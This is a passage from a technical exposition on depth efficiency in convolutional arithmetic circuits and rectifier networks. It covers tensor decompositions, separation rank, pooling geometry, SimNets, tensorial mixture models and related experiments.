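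Bruna (2026) obtained the missing control over singular values for a related model in *The Multiscale Single-Index Model*. The input is a tensor of order K with dimension d and independent Gaussian entries. Each layer takes weighted sums along one mode, using the same weight vector everywhere, and then applies a nonlinear function, until a single number remains. Bruna expands the resulting function of the input into parts of increasing polynomial degree, each with its own coefficient tensor. Under certain conditions, the matricizations of the higher-degree tensors have groups of about d^ρ singular values of size about d^(−ρ/2), for several values of ρ.

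The squares of the singular values in such a group add up to a constant, since d^ρ · d^(−ρ) = 1. A CP sum with far fewer than d^ρ terms therefore leaves an error that does not shrink as d grows. Bruna uses this to derive lower bounds on the error of shallow networks that approximate the model. The result requires that contributions to the higher-degree tensors do not cancel and that the nonlinear function has enough weight in its high-degree terms.

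### The machine-checked proof

Bentkamp, Blanchette and Klakow verified the theorem in Isabelle/HOL, a proof assistant that accepts a proof only if every step follows from the axioms of its logic. The work began as Bentkamp's master's thesis. *Expressiveness of Deep Learning* (Bentkamp, 2025) describes the formal version as a simplification and generalization of the original proof. The formal version covers the comparison between the deepest and the shallowest circuit, with and without shared weights, but not the circuits of intermediate depth. The original argument takes about eight pages, and the formal one about 2,000 lines, plus 5,000 lines of general libraries on matrices, tensors, polynomials and measure theory.

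Formalizing the proof led to a stronger theorem. The original induction alternates between matrix algebra and measure theory at every level. Bentkamp, Blanchette and Klakow separated the two and used measure theory only in the last step. They defined one polynomial in all the weights, the determinant of a suitable block of [𝒜], and gave an explicit choice of weights for which it is non-zero. Whenever the polynomial is non-zero, the CP rank is at least r^(N/2). The exceptional weight settings therefore lie within the zero set of a polynomial that is not identically zero, as in the four-patch circuit. This is a stronger property than having measure zero. Cohen and colleagues later found the same strengthening independently.

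The difference matters on real computers, which store weights with limited precision. Exceptional weight settings could have measure zero and still, in principle, lie within rounding error of every setting that a computer can store. For the zero set of a polynomial, algebraic geometry gives an upper bound on the volume of all points within a distance ε of it.

Bentkamp, Blanchette and Klakow calculated this bound for a circuit with 65,536 patches and 100 channels per layer. The bound is informative only if ε is below 2^(−170,000), whereas the precision of ordinary computer arithmetic is around 2^(−64). They conclude that the gap between deep and shallow circuits may be less dramatic in practice than the theorem suggests. Their calculation does not establish this, because it gives only an upper bound on the volume near the exceptional set, and the true volume could still be tiny.

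### Other depth separations

Most other results on depth concern particular functions. When Hackbusch and Kühn introduced the HT decomposition, they motivated it with a specific tensor that has a small HT decomposition but needs exponentially many CP terms. The theorem of Cohen and colleagues extends this to almost all tensors that an HT decomposition of a given size can produce.

Delalleau and Bengio's result is the closest predecessor among those on sum-product networks. They studied two families of networks, one of which has the shape of a full binary tree, much like a deep ConvAC. They showed that a network with one hidden layer needs exponentially many units to compute the functions of these families exactly, but they did not treat approximation. Neither family can represent arbitrary functions, however large the networks become.

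Martens and Medabalimi (2014) proved that, for every depth d, some functions have efficient sum-product networks of depth d + 1 but need super-polynomial size at depth d. Their result applies to a broad class of networks that includes ConvACs, in which product nodes multiply functions of disjoint sets of inputs and sum nodes add functions of the same inputs. It covers approximation only for the separation of depth 4 from depth 3, and it leaves open how common the separating functions are.

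Telgarsky, and Eldan and Shamir, worked with ordinary activation functions and with approximation from the start. *From Approximation to Emergence* (Zhao, 2026) presents Telgarsky's construction step by step. The construction begins with the tent map, which rises from 0 to 1 on the first half of the unit interval and falls back to 0 on the second half. Two ReLU units can compute the tent map on this interval, and applying it k times gives a sawtooth with 2^(k−1) peaks. A ReLU network with few layers can match all these peaks only if it is very wide, because otherwise the function it computes has too few linear pieces. In the version that Cohen and Shashua cite, a network with on the order of k³ layers and a constant number of units per layer computes a function that a network with on the order of k layers needs at least about 2^k units to approximate.

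Eldan and Shamir separated depth 3 from depth 2 with a function that oscillates with the input's distance from the origin. Their lower bound holds for unrestricted weights and for many activation functions. These two results give a lower bound on size at a fixed error, which the ConvAC theorem does not, but they concern specially constructed functions and do not establish that a typical deep network computes anything similar. The ConvAC theorem depends on product pooling, and Cohen and Shashua showed that depth efficiency is not complete in convolutional networks with ReLU and max pooling.

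*Every Layer Counts* (2026) proves an exponential depth hierarchy for ReLU networks in the L² sense. Earlier exponential lower bounds of this kind ruled out only networks with a single hidden layer, so they did not separate any two fixed depths of at least 3. For ConvACs, the 2015 theorem on intermediate depths already covered every pair of depths, though without a fixed error.

*Depth Separation for Neural Networks under Gaussian Measure* (2026) measures errors under a Gaussian distribution of inputs, whereas Eldan and Shamir used a heavy-tailed one, in which extreme inputs are more common. Its positive half, stated in the proof language Lean, shows how explicit such a result can be about error. For every input dimension d and every error ε up to 1, a depth-3 network approximates the target function with both hidden widths at most

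$$C\,d^{5/2}\,\frac{d+\log(1/\varepsilon)}{\varepsilon},$$

where C is a constant. *Algorithmic Separation between Constant-Depth and Logarithmic-Depth Neural Networks* (2026), which is mainly about learning, obtains its lower bound for constant-depth networks by approximating them with polynomials.

*Depth Lower Bounds for ReLU Networks with Binary Inputs* (Krishnan and Mossel, 2026) shows a clear gap between exact and approximate computation. It constructs functions of n inputs, each 0 or 1, that a ReLU network of depth n + 1 and constant width computes exactly. Any ReLU network of depth d and width w that does the same must have w^d at least proportional to 2^n, so its width can be polynomial in n only if its depth is at least on the order of n/log n. But if an exponentially small error is acceptable, the separation disappears for threshold circuits, another standard model, because a threshold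 circuit of polynomial size and constant depth can compute the truncated output.

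## What changes with ReLU and max pooling

The proof of the ConvAC theorem works because pooling multiplies values and therefore multiplies ranks. Ranks don't multiply this way in convolutional rectifier networks, the ordinary kind with ReLU activations and max or average pooling. Cohen and Shashua adapted the method to these networks and found that depth efficiency still holds with max pooling, but no longer for almost all weight settings.

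### Grid tensors

Where a ConvAC multiplies two values a and b, a rectifier network with max pooling computes g(a, b) = max(a, b, 0). Cohen and Shashua put this operation in place of multiplication in the tensor product:

$$(\mathcal{A}\otimes_g\mathcal{B})_{d_1\ldots d_{P+Q}}=g\big(\mathcal{A}_{d_1\ldots d_P},\,\mathcal{B}_{d_{P+1}\ldots d_{P+Q}}\big).$$

Replacing every ⊗ in the CP and HT decompositions with ⊗_g gives generalized tensor decompositions, which describe shallow and deep rectifier networks with the same layout as before. The construction requires g to be associative and commutative. Averaging is not associative, so for average pooling Cohen and Shashua use the sum max(a, 0) + max(b, 0). This sum differs from the average only by a constant factor, which the next layer's weights can absorb.

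A maximum does not expand into a sum of products, so a rectifier network has no coefficient tensor. Cohen and Shashua work with the function's values instead. They fix M patches, the templates **x**⁽¹⁾, …, **x**⁽ᴹ⁾, and evaluate the network on all M^N images that consist entirely of templates. The scores form the grid tensor:

$$\mathcal{A}(h_y)_{d_1\ldots d_N}=h_y\big(\mathbf{x}^{(d_1)},\ldots,\mathbf{x}^{(d_N)}\big).$$

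Let F be the M×M matrix with the value of f_d on template i in row i, column d. A channel with weight vector **a** then takes the values F**a** on the M templates, and the grid tensor of the shallow network is

$$\mathcal{A}(h_y)=\sum_{z=1}^{Z}a^y_z\cdot(F\mathbf{a}^{z,1})\otimes_g\cdots\otimes_g(F\mathbf{a}^{z,N}).$$

If F is invertible, suitable weights give a channel any desired values on the templates. Some choice of templates makes F invertible if the representation functions are continuous and linearly independent. Some choice of ReLU neurons makes F invertible for any distinct templates. With ordinary multiplication and an invertible F, the grid tensor has the same ranks as the coefficient tensor, so the earlier theorem carries over.

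With the new operation, a single channel can have a rank above 1. Multiplying each entry of (1, 4) by each entry of (2, 3) gives the matrix with rows (2, 3) and (8, 12), which has rank 1. Taking the maximum of each pair instead gives the matrix with rows (2, 3) and (4, 4), which has rank 2. The number of channels is therefore no longer an upper bound on the rank of the matricization.

### Which networks can represent every function

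An architecture is universal if it can represent any function when its size is unlimited. Networks with max pooling are universal on the template grid. To prove this, Cohen and Shashua use two channels to build a network that outputs 1 for one chosen image and 0 for all others. The first channel always outputs 1. At each position, the second outputs 0 if the patch matches the chosen image's patch there and 1 otherwise, so its maximum over all positions is 0 only for the chosen image. Subtracting the second channel from the first gives the required function. Every grid tensor is a weighted sum of M^N such functions, so 2 · M^N channels suffice. A deep network can copy the channels from layer to layer and take the same maximum in stages.

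Average pooling is not universal. In a shallow network, it makes the score a sum of functions of single patches. The interleaved matricization is then

$$[\mathcal{A}(h_y)]=\mathbf{v}\mathbf{1}^{\top}+\mathbf{1}\mathbf{u}^{\top},$$

where **1** is a vector of ones, **v** collects the contributions of the odd-numbered patches and **u** those of the even-numbered ones. This matrix has rank at most 2, however many channels the network has.

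A sum of one-patch terms cannot represent a function that outputs 1 when two patches match and 0 otherwise. In any such sum, the scores for dark–dark and light–light add up to the same total as the scores for dark–light and light–dark, because both totals contain the same four terms. For the matching function, the first total is 2 and the second is 0.

The deep network with average pooling does better, but its last pooling step still only adds a function of the left half of the patches to a function of the right half. Its matrix has rank at most 2 · M^(N/4), while a general matrix of this size has rank M^(N/2).

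Larger convolution windows do not make a shallow network with average pooling universal unless they are very large. Cohen and Shashua proved that such a network, with one hidden layer, is not universal if each window covers fewer than N/2 + 1 − log_M N positions. For N = 1,024 patches and M = 100 templates, this rules out windows of up to 511 positions. The score is then a sum of N functions that each depend on one window, and the CP rank of such a sum is lower than that of almost all tensors. Fully connected ReLU networks remain universal because their hidden units receive the whole image. Neither proof covers the average-pooling networks that practitioners use, which stack many layers of overlapping windows.

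### An exponential gap for some weights

Depth efficiency compares the sizes of networks, so it is informative only if the shallow network can compute the function at some size. Cohen and Shashua therefore continued with max pooling alone. They proved that, for some weight settings of the deep network, a shallow rectifier network needs at least

$$\min(r_0,M)^{N/2}\cdot\frac{2}{MN}$$

channels to compute the same function.

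As before, the proof compares the ranks of interleaved matrices. In a single shallow channel, each entry of the matrix is the largest of three numbers: one that depends on the row, one that depends on the column, and zero. The row's number is the maximum of N/2 values, one for each odd-numbered patch, and each patch has M possible values. The matrix therefore has at most MN/2 different row numbers, even though it has M^(N/2) rows. Rows with the same number are identical, so the rank is at most MN/2 for one channel and Z · MN/2 for Z channels.

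For the deep network, the proof uses a version of the matching function from the four-patch circuit. Let r = min(r₀, M). At every position, channel γ of the first layer outputs 0 on template γ and 1 on the other templates. After pooling within a pair, channel γ is 0 only if both patches are template γ. The sum of the r channels is therefore r − 1 if both patches are the same one of the first r templates, and r otherwise. The later layers keep the maximum over all pairs, so the final score is r − 1 if every pair matches in this way, and r otherwise. With two templates, this is 2 minus the matching function. The corresponding matrix has r^(N/2) diagonal entries of r − 1 and r everywhere else, so its rank is at least r^(N/2).

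For 64 patches with M = r₀ = 2, the bound is 2²⁶, or about 67 million channels, compared with 4.3 billion for a ConvAC of the same sizes. Both bounds grow exponentially with N. The proof again relies on matrix rank, so it also rules out arbitrarily close approximation by narrower networks. The construction uses the same weights at every position, so the result also holds for deep networks with weight sharing.

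### Why depth efficiency is incomplete

Other weight settings give a deep rectifier network no advantage. Suppose that on every template the first-layer channels output 1 at odd-numbered positions and 0 at even-numbered ones. Pooling within a pair then keeps only the value from the odd-numbered patch. If the later layers have weights of 1 at odd-numbered positions and 0 at even-numbered ones, pooling keeps only the odd-numbered value at every level, so only the first patch can affect the score.

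If all the weights change slightly, the larger value in each window stays larger, so pooling still discards everything from the other patches. The score may vary a little with the first patch, but a shallow network with one channel can reproduce it by taking the required value at the first patch and 0 at all others. This works for every sufficiently small change, so the weight settings that allow it fill a region of positive volume. If the weights come from a continuous distribution whose density is positive everywhere, the deep network's weights fall in this region with positive probability, so depth efficiency is incomplete.

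A network with shared weights cannot process odd and even positions differently, so Cohen and Shashua used another construction for this case. They numbered the templates from 1 to M and made each first-layer channel output the template's number. The maximum over a window then depends only on the highest-numbered template in it. Sums with positive weights preserve this order, so the final score depends only on the highest-numbered template in the whole image. A shallow network with one channel can compute this score, and small changes to the weights do not alter the order.

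In a ConvAC, by contrast, a small change to the weights almost always restores the matrix's exponential rank, because multiplying by a value near zero reduces a patch's influence without removing it. But the score changes only slightly, so a one-channel circuit that matched the original function exactly still approximates the new one with a small error. If some fixed error is acceptable, ConvACs therefore also have a region of weights with positive volume in which a single shallow channel is enough. The distinction between complete and incomplete depth efficiency thus concerns exact or arbitrarily close computation, and it may matter much less at the accuracy a practical task requires.

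### What the templates have to cover

The universality and one-channel results assume covering templates, meaning that a network's scores on the template grid determine everything that matters for classification. The exponential lower bound does not need this assumption, because two networks that differ on even one grid image compute different functions.

If each patch is a single grey pixel with 256 possible values, 256 templates cover every case. For larger patches, Cohen and Shashua rely on Zoran and Weiss's finding about modelling patches with mixtures of 64 Gaussians. That finding supports the assumption only loosely, because each Gaussian describes a range of patches, and two networks that agree on one patch in that range may disagree on another.

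The one-channel result does not depend heavily on the assumption, however. Suppose all inputs are bounded and one representation function is constant, like a neuron with zero weights and a positive bias. The first-layer channels can then output exactly 1 at odd-numbered positions for every possible patch, not just the templates. After small changes to the weights, the same value is still the larger one in every window. The score is then a weighted sum of the first patch's representation functions, a sum that one shallow channel computes on all inputs.

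### How common the gap is

Positive volume can still mean a very small share of weight settings. Cohen and Shashua argue, but do not prove, that depth efficiency becomes more common as the deep network gains channels. They reason that at each level, every channel in a pooling window produces a matrix whose rank depends on its random weights. The next convolution takes weighted sums of these matrices, and such a sum almost always has a rank at least as high as that of any of its terms. With more channels, the highest rank among the terms is likely to be larger.

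The missing step is a rule for how the rank changes under g. With max pooling and no ReLU, combining two matrices never gives a rank below the smaller of their two ranks. With ReLU, two matrices of negative numbers combine into a matrix of zeros, so the rank can drop to zero.

Cohen and Shashua therefore simulated a deep network with N = 8 patches and M = 3 templates. They set F to the identity matrix and drew the weights uniformly from the interval [−1, 1]. For each of three widths (2, 4 and 8 channels in every hidden layer), they ran 1,000 trials and computed the rank of the resulting matrix. As the width increased, the distribution of ranks shifted towards the maximum, 3⁴ = 81.

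This agrees with their argument, but the networks are too small to show an exponential gap in size. One channel of a shallow network can have rank 12 here, so even a rank of 81 implies only that a shallow network needs at least seven channels. Results for uniformly random weights are also weak evidence about trained weights.

### The case for ConvACs

Cohen and Shashua concluded that ConvACs benefit more from depth than rectifier networks do, and attributed the popularity of rectifier networks mainly to history. They conjectured that ConvACs might be superior if they could be trained effectively.

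They supported the conjecture with two comparisons between the architectures. For almost all weights of a deep ConvAC, a shallow rectifier network needs at least min(r₀, M)^(N/2) · 2/(MN) channels to compute the same function. In the other direction, for a set of weights of positive measure, a deep rectifier network computes a function that a shallow ConvAC can compute with one channel. But both comparisons are between a deep network and a shallow one, so neither identifies a function that a small deep ConvAC can compute and a deep rectifier network of similar size cannot. On the template grid, for instance, small deep networks of both kinds can compute the matching function.

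The conjecture also depends on whether ConvACs can be trained well, and long products make this difficult. Multiplying 1,024 factors of 0.1 gives 10^−1024, which ordinary double-precision arithmetic rounds to zero. Its natural logarithm, about −2,358, is easy to store. In the logarithmic form of the circuit, implementations keep the sums of exponentials in range by subtracting the largest logarithm first and adding it back afterwards. But logarithms require positive numbers, so the simplest version of this method excludes the negative weights that the ConvAC theorem allows.

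SimNets, which Cohen and Shashua proposed in *SimNets* (2014), include this calculation as a special case. They have two basic operations. One measures the similarity between a patch and a template, either by a weighted inner product or by a weighted distance. The other, MEX, combines n values c₁, …, c_n:

$$\mathrm{MEX}_\beta\{c_i\}=\frac1\beta\log\Big(\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}\exp(\beta c_i)\Big).$$

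MEX approaches the minimum of its inputs cᵢ as β goes to minus infinity, their average as β goes to zero, and their maximum as β goes to infinity. With β = 1 and a learned offset added to each cᵢ, it computes a ConvAC's weighted sum on a log scale, up to an additive constant.

*Deep SimNets* (Cohen, Sharir and Shashua, 2015) compared a two-layer SimNet with a small convolutional network that came with Caffe, a deep-learning library. The SimNet had fewer than half as many parameters and needed about 40 percent fewer arithmetic operations per image.

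| Image benchmark | Caffe network, test accuracy | Two-layer SimNet, test accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 (10 kinds of object) | 81.1% | 85.5% |
| CIFAR-100 (100 kinds of object) | 52.4% | 54.6% |
| SVHN (house numbers) | 94.0% | 93.8% |

The SimNet's advantage disappeared in large networks. A three-layer SimNet with 192 channels per layer reached 92.18 percent on CIFAR-10, while the best comparable convolutional network reached 92.75 percent. When Cohen and colleagues shrank the SimNet and another convolutional network to about 5,000 parameters each, the SimNet was again more accurate, at 76.8 percent versus 72.3 percent.

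Cohen and Shashua later cited these experiments as successful training of ConvACs, but neither SimNet used product pooling between its layers. The two-layer network used max pooling, and the three-layer one used max and average pooling. *Deep SimNets* attributes the gains to the richer similarity measure, which has little to do with depth efficiency. The comparison with the Caffe network also favored the SimNet, because its training settings were tuned while the Caffe network kept its defaults.

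### ConvACs as probability models

Sharir, Cohen and colleagues (2016), in *Tensorial Mixture Models*, tested actual ConvACs and found a use for them that does not depend on greater expressive power. In a tensorial mixture model, the representation functions are probability densities, such as Gaussians, that describe M types of patch. The coefficient tensor gives the probability of each combination of types:

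$$P(X)=\sum_{d_1,\ldots,d_N}P(d_1,\ldots,d_N)\prod_{i=1}^{N}P(\mathbf{x}_i\mid d_i).$$

A ConvAC computes this sum without listing its M^N terms. To make the tensor a valid probability table, Sharir and colleagues require the weights of each channel to be non-negative and add up to 1. They prove that depth efficiency still holds under this restriction.

Such a model can classify an image with missing patches without filling them in. It adds up the probabilities of all possible completions, and for a missing patch this amounts to replacing every density value with 1, the total probability under each density. In the four-patch circuit, with weights of ½ in the second convolution, the factor for the first pair is

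$$\tfrac12f_1(\mathbf{x}_1)f_1(\mathbf{x}_2)+\tfrac12f_2(\mathbf{x}_1)f_2(\mathbf{x}_2).$$

If patch 2 is missing, the factor becomes ½f₁(x₁) + ½f₂(x₁), and the rest of the computation stays the same. The method works because the integral of a sum is the sum of the integrals, and the integral of a product of functions of different patches is the product of their integrals. An integral can't be moved inside a ReLU or a maximum in this way.

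If the model describes the data correctly, the resulting classification is optimal whenever the pattern of missing values does not depend on what those values are. Training the model does not require knowing this pattern, but ordinary networks can be sensitive to it. When Sharir and colleagues trained a standard convolutional network on handwritten digits with 25 percent of the pixels missing, its accuracy was 98.9 percent on test images with the same share missing, but 32.4 percent on images with 90 percent missing.

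They also trained a tensorial mixture model, which is a ConvAC, and an ordinary convolutional network to recognize speech sounds in TIMIT, a collection of recorded speech. Both reached 78 percent accuracy on complete recordings. With half of the audio samples missing at random, the mixture model reached 63 percent. The convolutional network reached 34 percent when average values filled the gaps and 48 percent with standard methods for reconstructing audio. The mixture model did better on incomplete recordings because it can easily sum over missing values.

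Product pooling did not replace ReLU and max pooling in image classification, and the conjecture of superiority still lacks strong experimental support. The tensor methods found a more lasting use in probabilistic circuits, which are networks of weighted sums and products that represent probability distributions. Tensorial mixture models are decomposable and smooth circuits, meaning that their products combine functions of separate variables and their sums combine functions of the same variables. *On Probabilistic Inference Through Parametric Tensor Decomposition in Base Tensor Networks* (2026) identifies such structural restrictions as what makes these circuits tractable, meaning that they can be used to answer questions about probabilities exactly and efficiently.

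Loconte et al. treat the HT decomposition as one deep circuit among many and assemble new architectures from interchangeable blocks of sums and products. A single line of code can now build the circuit for a CP decomposition, using the Python library described in cirkit's *Tensor Compression using the CP Factorization as a Circuit*.

*On the Relationship Between Monotone and Squared Probabilistic Circuits* (2024) also revisits the restriction to non-negative weights. It studies circuits with negative or complex weights, which yield valid probabilities because the model squares the magnitude of the output, and proposes a class of circuits that combines features of squared and non-negative circuits.

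Size is another obstacle, because the weight matrices in the sum layers grow quickly with the number of channels. *Scaling Probabilistic Circuits via Monarch Matrices* (2025) replaces these matrices with products of sparse ones, which makes much larger circuits practical. Even these circuits still model images less well than neural networks do.

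## How pooling windows decide which parts of an image can interact

The depth theorem concerns the number of channels a circuit needs, and doesn't explain why the functions a deep circuit can compute should suit photographs. In *Inductive Bias of Deep Convolutional Networks through Pooling Geometry*, Cohen and Shashua (2016) looked for an explanation in how a ConvAC relates different parts of its input. "Inductive bias" means the assumptions a learning method brings to the data, here through the functions the network can represent. They showed that the pooling windows determine which groups of patches a circuit of practical size can relate in complicated ways, and which it can relate only in simple ones.

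### Separation rank

Take a partition of the patches into two groups, I and J, and write X_I and X_J for the patches in each. The separation rank of a function h with respect to this partition is the smallest R for which

$$h(X)=\sum_{\nu=1}^{R}g_\nu(X_I)\,g'_\nu(X_J)$$

holds for some functions g_ν and g′_ν. Beylkin and Mohlenkamp introduced the measure in 2002 for numerical work with functions of many variables, and quantum chemists have since used it too.

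A function of separation rank 1, also called separable, is a single product g(X_I)g′(X_J). Changing the patches in J rescales its value by a factor that does not depend on the patches in I, so the function cannot measure how well the two groups match. If the function is a probability density, the two groups are statistically independent. The function f₁(x₁)f₁(x₂) + f₂(x₁)f₂(x₂), which measures whether two patches match in brightness, has separation rank 2. A sum g(X_I) + g′(X_J) has rank at most 2, which is why shallow rectifier networks with average pooling had such a low rank.

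The separation rank of a general function can be infinite, but for a ConvAC with linearly independent representation functions, it equals the rank of [𝒜]_{I,J}, the matricization of the coefficient tensor for the partition (I, J).

One half of the proof uses the fact that a matrix of rank R is a sum of R products of a column vector and a row vector. The entries of each column vector are coefficients for the products of representation functions over the patches in I, so the vector defines a function g_ν. Each row vector defines a function g′_ν in the same way. The R products g_ν g′_ν add up to h, so the separation rank is at most R.

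The other half has to allow for functions g_ν and g′_ν that are not built from the representation functions at all. Suppose that R products of such functions add up to h. Cohen and Shashua split each g_ν into p_ν + δ_ν, where p_ν is a weighted sum of products of representation functions and δ_ν is orthogonal to all such products (the integral of δ_ν times any of them is zero). They split g′_ν into p′_ν + δ′_ν in the same way. Multiplying out gives

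$$h=\sum_{\nu=1}^{R}p_\nu p'_\nu+(\text{terms that contain a }\delta_\nu\text{ or a }\delta'_\nu).$$

The terms in brackets are orthogonal to every product of representation functions over all N patches. Both h and the first sum are linear combinations of such products, so their difference, which equals the sum of the terms in brackets, is too. That sum is therefore orthogonal to itself, so it is zero. This leaves h as a sum of R products of functions built from the representation functions. Because the representation functions are linearly independent, the coefficients on both sides must agree, so [𝒜]_{I,J} is a sum of R matrices of rank 1.

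The argument requires square-integrable functions. ReLU neurons are not square-integrable over all possible inputs, but they are if the pixel values are bounded. If one representation function is a weighted sum of the others, replacing it with that sum gives a smaller tensor to which the result applies.

Separation rank explains the two matrix ranks found earlier for the four-patch circuit, 1 under the left–right partition and 4 under the interleaved one. The left–right rank is 1 because the function h is a product of a test on the left half and a test on the right half. The interleaved partition puts the two patches in each test on opposite sides, so h needs a sum of four products, one for each combination of dark and light in patches 1 and 3. No choice of weights could raise the left–right rank of this circuit, because the second convolution has only one channel and passes only one number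 from each half to the last pooling step.

For any partition, almost all weights give a circuit its maximum possible rank, by the same determinant argument as in the depth theorem. It is therefore enough to study the maximum.

### Rank and distance from separable functions

Separation rank counts products without regard to how much each contributes. Cohen and Shashua therefore compared it with a second measure, the L² distance from h to the nearest separable function, divided by the L² norm of h. If the representation functions are orthonormal and σ₁ ≥ σ₂ ≥ … are the singular values of [𝒜]_{I,J}, this distance is

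$$D=\sqrt{1-\frac{\sigma_1^2}{\sigma_1^2+\sigma_2^2+\cdots}}.$$

The best separable approximation keeps only the largest singular value. A function with separation rank R has R non-zero singular values, and the largest accounts for at least 1/R of the total squared norm, so the distance D is at most √(1 − 1/R).

A high separation rank does not guarantee a large distance D, as the matching function for 64 patches shows. Under the interleaved partition, D is practically 1 when dark and light pairs have equal weight. It falls to 0.52 when light pairs have weight 0.1, and to 0.06 when they have weight 0.01. The rank is 2³² in all three cases.

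D also doesn't distinguish well between large ranks and enormous ones. At a rank of 100, D can already be as high as 0.995, and its upper limit is 1. The difference between a rank of 100 and a rank of 10³² shows up only in how well a sum of many products can approximate the function, and that accuracy depends on all the singular values.

Cohen and Shashua translated their bounds on rank into bounds on the distance D. For the lower bound, they used a particular setting of the weights that makes all the non-zero singular values equal. Almost all settings of the weights reach the maximum rank, but Cohen and Shashua proved no similar result for the distance and left its typical size to future research.

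### Partitions that a deep circuit favours

The theorem concerns a deep circuit that pools in fours, with L = log₄ N hidden layers. Let S be the number of first-layer pooling windows that the partition splits, meaning that some of the window's four patches belong to I and some to J. Then

$$\max\ \operatorname{rank}[\mathcal{A}]_{I,J}\;\ge\;\min(r_0,M)^S.$$

To prove this, Cohen and Shashua chose weights that make the circuit compute a larger version of the matching function. Each of the first r = min(r₀, M) channels passes on one representation function, and the next convolution adds these channels up after pooling. For one window, this gives the sum over γ of f_γ(x₁)f_γ(x₂)f_γ(x₃)f_γ(x₄). The corresponding matrix has rank r if the partition splits the window, and rank 1 if all four patches are on the same side, because it is then a single row or column. The later layers multiply the windows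 together, and since the rank of a Kronecker product is the product of the ranks, the total rank is r^S.

The upper bound comes from capping the rank of each block of patches, starting with single patches and ending with the whole image. A single patch has a cap of 1. The cap of a larger block is the product of its four parts' caps and the number of channels in the layer that joins them, unless that product exceeds M^m, where m is the number of the block's patches on whichever side of the partition has fewer of them. In that case the cap is M^m, because a matrix's rank cannot exceed its number of rows or columns. If a block lies wholly on one side, m = 0, so its cap is 1 regardless of how many channels the circuit has inside it.

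With ordinary 2×2 windows, the interleaved partition groups the patches like the black and white squares of a chessboard. This partition splits all N/4 windows, so the rank is at least min(r₀, M)^(N/4), which is exponential in the number of patches. Cutting the image into left and right halves puts each quadrant entirely on one side. All four quadrants then have a cap of 1, and the rank is at most r_{L−1}, the number of channels in the last hidden layer.

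For a 32×32-pixel image with M = 2 and 128 channels in every layer, the chessboard partition gives a rank of at least 2²⁵⁶, or about 10⁷⁷, while the left–right partition gives a rank of at most 128. Raising the left–right rank to 2²⁵⁶ would require 2²⁵⁶ channels in the last hidden layer.

The low rank between the halves depends on the cut following the edges of the pooling windows. If the cut is one pixel further to the right, after column 17 instead of column 16, it passes through 16 of the 2×2 windows, and the maximum rank is at least 2¹⁶ = 65,536. Most of this rank comes from interactions between adjacent pixels on either side of the cut, and the circuit is no better at modeling interactions between distant parts of the image than before. A high separation rank means that some patches in one group interact strongly with some in the other, possibly only along the border. The theorem's upper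 and lower bounds are also far apart for many partitions. Later work narrowed this gap using minimum cuts in the circuit's tensor network.

### Why shallow circuits have no favourites

A shallow circuit multiplies all patches together at once, so every pair of patches is equally close in the circuit. The earlier bound for the interleaved partition therefore holds for every partition. With Z channels, the separation rank is at most min(Z, M^m), where m is now the number of patches in the smaller group.

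If the shallow circuit shares its weights across positions, its coefficient tensor is symmetric, so the rank of a given function depends only on the sizes of the two groups. Without sharing, one function can have different ranks under partitions with the same group sizes, although the maximum rank over all weights is the same for each of these partitions.

Cohen and Shashua conclude from this contrast with deep circuits that the benefit of depth is the ability to model strong interactions across the partitions that the pooling windows favour. They argue that square windows suit natural images because nearby pixels are more strongly correlated than distant ones.

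This last step relies on intuition, because separation rank describes the function that classifies the images, not the correlations between their pixels. Two neighbouring pixels that nearly always have the same colour are strongly correlated, yet a classifier may need only one of them. The theorem does not establish how much interaction a good classifier of photographs requires, or between which regions. Later researchers measured correlations in real data to address this.

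### Changing the windows

The proof does not require the four patches in a window to be neighbours. If the four-patch circuit pooled patch 1 with patch 3 and patch 2 with patch 4, each window would combine a patch from the left half with one from the right half. The left–right rank would then be 4, and the interleaved rank would drop to 1.

Cohen and Shashua tested a two-dimensional version of this change. Their mirror windows pool each position with its reflections across the vertical midline, the horizontal midline, and both. In their review of this work, Cohen and colleagues suggest such windows for detecting symmetry in medical images.

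The table shows the theorem's results for both designs, for a 32×32 image with M = 2 and 128 channels in every layer. For the mirror windows, each layer is assumed to fold the image along both middle lines.

| Partition | Maximum rank, square windows | Maximum rank, mirror windows |
|---|---|---|
| Left half against right half | at most 128 | at least 2²⁵⁶ |
| Columns 2–3, 6–7, …, 30–31 against the other columns | at least 2²⁵⁶ | at most 128 |
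| Chessboard | at least 2²⁵⁶ | at least 2²⁵⁶ |

The result for the striped partition is the opposite of the result for the two halves. The stripes are two pixels wide and begin at the second column, so they split every 2×2 window, but repeated folding does not join columns from different groups until the last layer. The chessboard splits the first-layer windows of both designs, so both handle it well.

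### The blob experiment

To see whether the window shape matters in trained networks, Cohen and Shashua generated binary images of 32×32 pixels. Each image shows a blob, a randomly distorted oval with some pixels missing from its interior. They defined two scores between 0 and 1 for each blob:

- Closedness is the number of pixels in the blob divided by the number in its closure. To compute the closure, a program first turns on every pixel next to one that is on, and then turns off every pixel next to one that is off. This fills small gaps and leaves large shapes roughly as they were.
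- Symmetry compares the blob with its left–right mirror image within the smallest rectangle that contains it. The score is the number of pixels that the two have in common, divided by the number of pixels in the blob.

For each score, the top 40 percent of images received the label "high", the bottom 40 percent received the label "low", and the middle 20 percent received no label. This gave two classification tasks, each with 20,000 training images and 4,000 test images. Judging closedness requires comparing neighbouring pixels, while judging symmetry requires comparing pixels that may be far apart.

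The deep ConvACs had five hidden layers, each of which pooled four positions at a time. Every patch was a single pixel, and two representation functions returned its value b and 1 − b. In each run, all hidden layers had the same number of channels, between 8 and 128. Networks with square windows were clearly more accurate on closedness, as were networks with mirror windows on symmetry.

The circuits' main difficulty was fitting the training images, not generalizing to the test images. The wrong pooling windows could cause this by limiting the functions a circuit can represent, but so could training that fails to find good weights.

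Cohen and Shashua then repeated the experiment with ReLU activations, once with average pooling and once with max pooling. The window shape that did better on each task was the same as before, even though the theorem does not cover these networks. They also trained shallow networks of all three kinds. The shallow ConvACs had between 64 and 4,096 channels, and the table gives the approximate accuracy of the best ones.

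| Shallow network | Closedness | Symmetry |
|---|---|---|
| ConvAC, 4,096 channels | 62% | 77% |
| ReLU with average pooling | 58% | 55% |
| ReLU with max pooling | chance | chance |

The shallow ConvAC did worse than the deep one on both tasks, even when the deep one had the less suitable windows. Cohen and Shashua attribute this to the low separation ranks of shallow circuits.

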